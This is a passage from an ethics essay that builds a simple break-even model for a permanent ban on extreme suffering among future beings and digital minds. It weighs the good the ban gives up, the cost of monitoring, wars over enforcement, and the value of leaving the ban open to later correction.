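The wider scopes conflict much more with people's rights. Forbidding parenthood would violate the rights of people who already exist, as would a duty to rescue that took up their whole lives. For digital minds, rights might require more than any ban on suffering would. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

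### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much weight someone must give to extreme suffering for a ban to be worthwhile. Suppose a future without the ban contains *R* good lives for every life of extreme suffering. The ban removes a share *g* of the good lives and a share *s* of the lives of extreme suffering. If one life of extreme suffering cancels out *w* good lives, the ban breaks even when

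*w* = *R* × *g* / *s*.

The table compares the narrowest ban with two wider ones that cover foreseen suffering. The shares are guesses, chosen because most agony in a large future would probably be a side effect. Vinding's example gives an *R* of 100 million. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, which gives an *R* of 10 billion.

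| Ban | Good lost | Extreme suffering prevented | Break-even weight if *R* is 1,000 | If *R* is 100 million | If *R* is 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme, intended only** | 0.1% | 20% | 5 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| **Extreme, foreseen as well, with safeguards** | 5% | 80% | 63 | 6.3 million | 630 million |
| **All, foreseen as well** | 60% | 90% | 667 | 67 million | 6.7 billion |

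In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If a life of agony were also a thousand times as intense as a typical happy life, it would have 4,000 to 10,000 times the weight. In Vinding's future, even the narrowest ban would then be justified only if it gave up less than about one 50,000th of the good.

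That result depends on knowing in advance that the future will go so well. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of Vinding's ratio and a 1 percent chance of an equally large future with one life of agony for every ten good ones. The expected amount of agony is then about one life per 1,000 good ones, almost all of it from the terrible future. At that ratio, the first column of weights applies, and the narrowest ban breaks even at a weight of 5. So the case for a ban depends largely on how likely terrible futures are, and the narrowest ban would do more if sadistic rulers caused much of the agony in them.

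A wide ban has to be better than a narrower ban as well as better than no ban. Moving from the second ban to the third gives up another 55 percent of the good and prevents another 10 percent of the extreme suffering. With an *R* of 1,000, that step requires a weight of 5,500, even though the third ban breaks even at 667 when compared with no ban. The model leaves out milder suffering, which is most of what the third ban is meant to prevent, so it understates the case for that ban if milder suffering matters a lot in total.

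For someone who thinks no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering, *w* is infinite. That person would choose the third ban for its extra 10 percent, no matter how much good it prevented.

### Monitoring

A ban that covers digital minds needs some way to inspect privately owned computers. If inspection uses 1 percent of a civilization's resources and *R* is 1,000, the narrowest ban's break-even weight rises from 5 to 55, while the widest ban's rises only from 667 to 678. Most of the loss from a narrow ban may therefore come from checking that people obey it.

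Inspecting only large computers would take fewer resources, but suffering could then be hidden on small ones. Inspecting minds would mean reading their inner states, which many of them might reasonably resent. News from other stars would arrive so late that inspectors would have to travel with the settlers or be built into their machines from the start.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society could become so vigilant about moral error that it does great harm or stifles the openness it needs to make progress. A broader ban would increase this danger. Inspectors looking for torture could ignore most of what a mind feels, but a ban on all suffering would require them to watch for every disappointment.

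### Conflict over enforcement

Vinding cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that civilizations spread across space are likely to live in constant fear of war. Other writers dispute that forecast, but a permanent ban would give these civilizations another reason to fight. A settlement falsely accused of torture might still refuse to let armed inspectors in.

Wars cause agony, so they reduce *s* in the model. If wars over enforcement caused a fifth as much agony as the future would otherwise contain, the narrowest ban would prevent no agony on balance. Even giving suffering infinite weight could not then justify the ban. People who care only about suffering therefore have as much reason as anyone to prefer a ban that other societies will accept without a fight.

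### Lost chances to correct the ban

A permanent mistake loses far more value than a temporary one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the ban wrongly excludes something worth 30 percent of the future's value, such as a kind of mind that inspectors mistakenly believe is always in agony. The expected loss is 3 percent of the future's value, thirty times the direct loss assumed for the narrowest ban. Even leaving out losses from monitoring, adding this would raise that ban's break-even weight from 5 to 155. If later generations could correct the mistake within a century, they would avoid almost all of this loss.

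Permanence can also preserve the opposite mistake, a definition of agony that wrongly leaves out some kind of mind. If nobody could extend the definition, the ban might prevent 10 percent of extreme suffering instead of 20, which would double the break-even weight. Letting later generations add new kinds of victims after a trial period, as suggested earlier, would avoid most of that loss.
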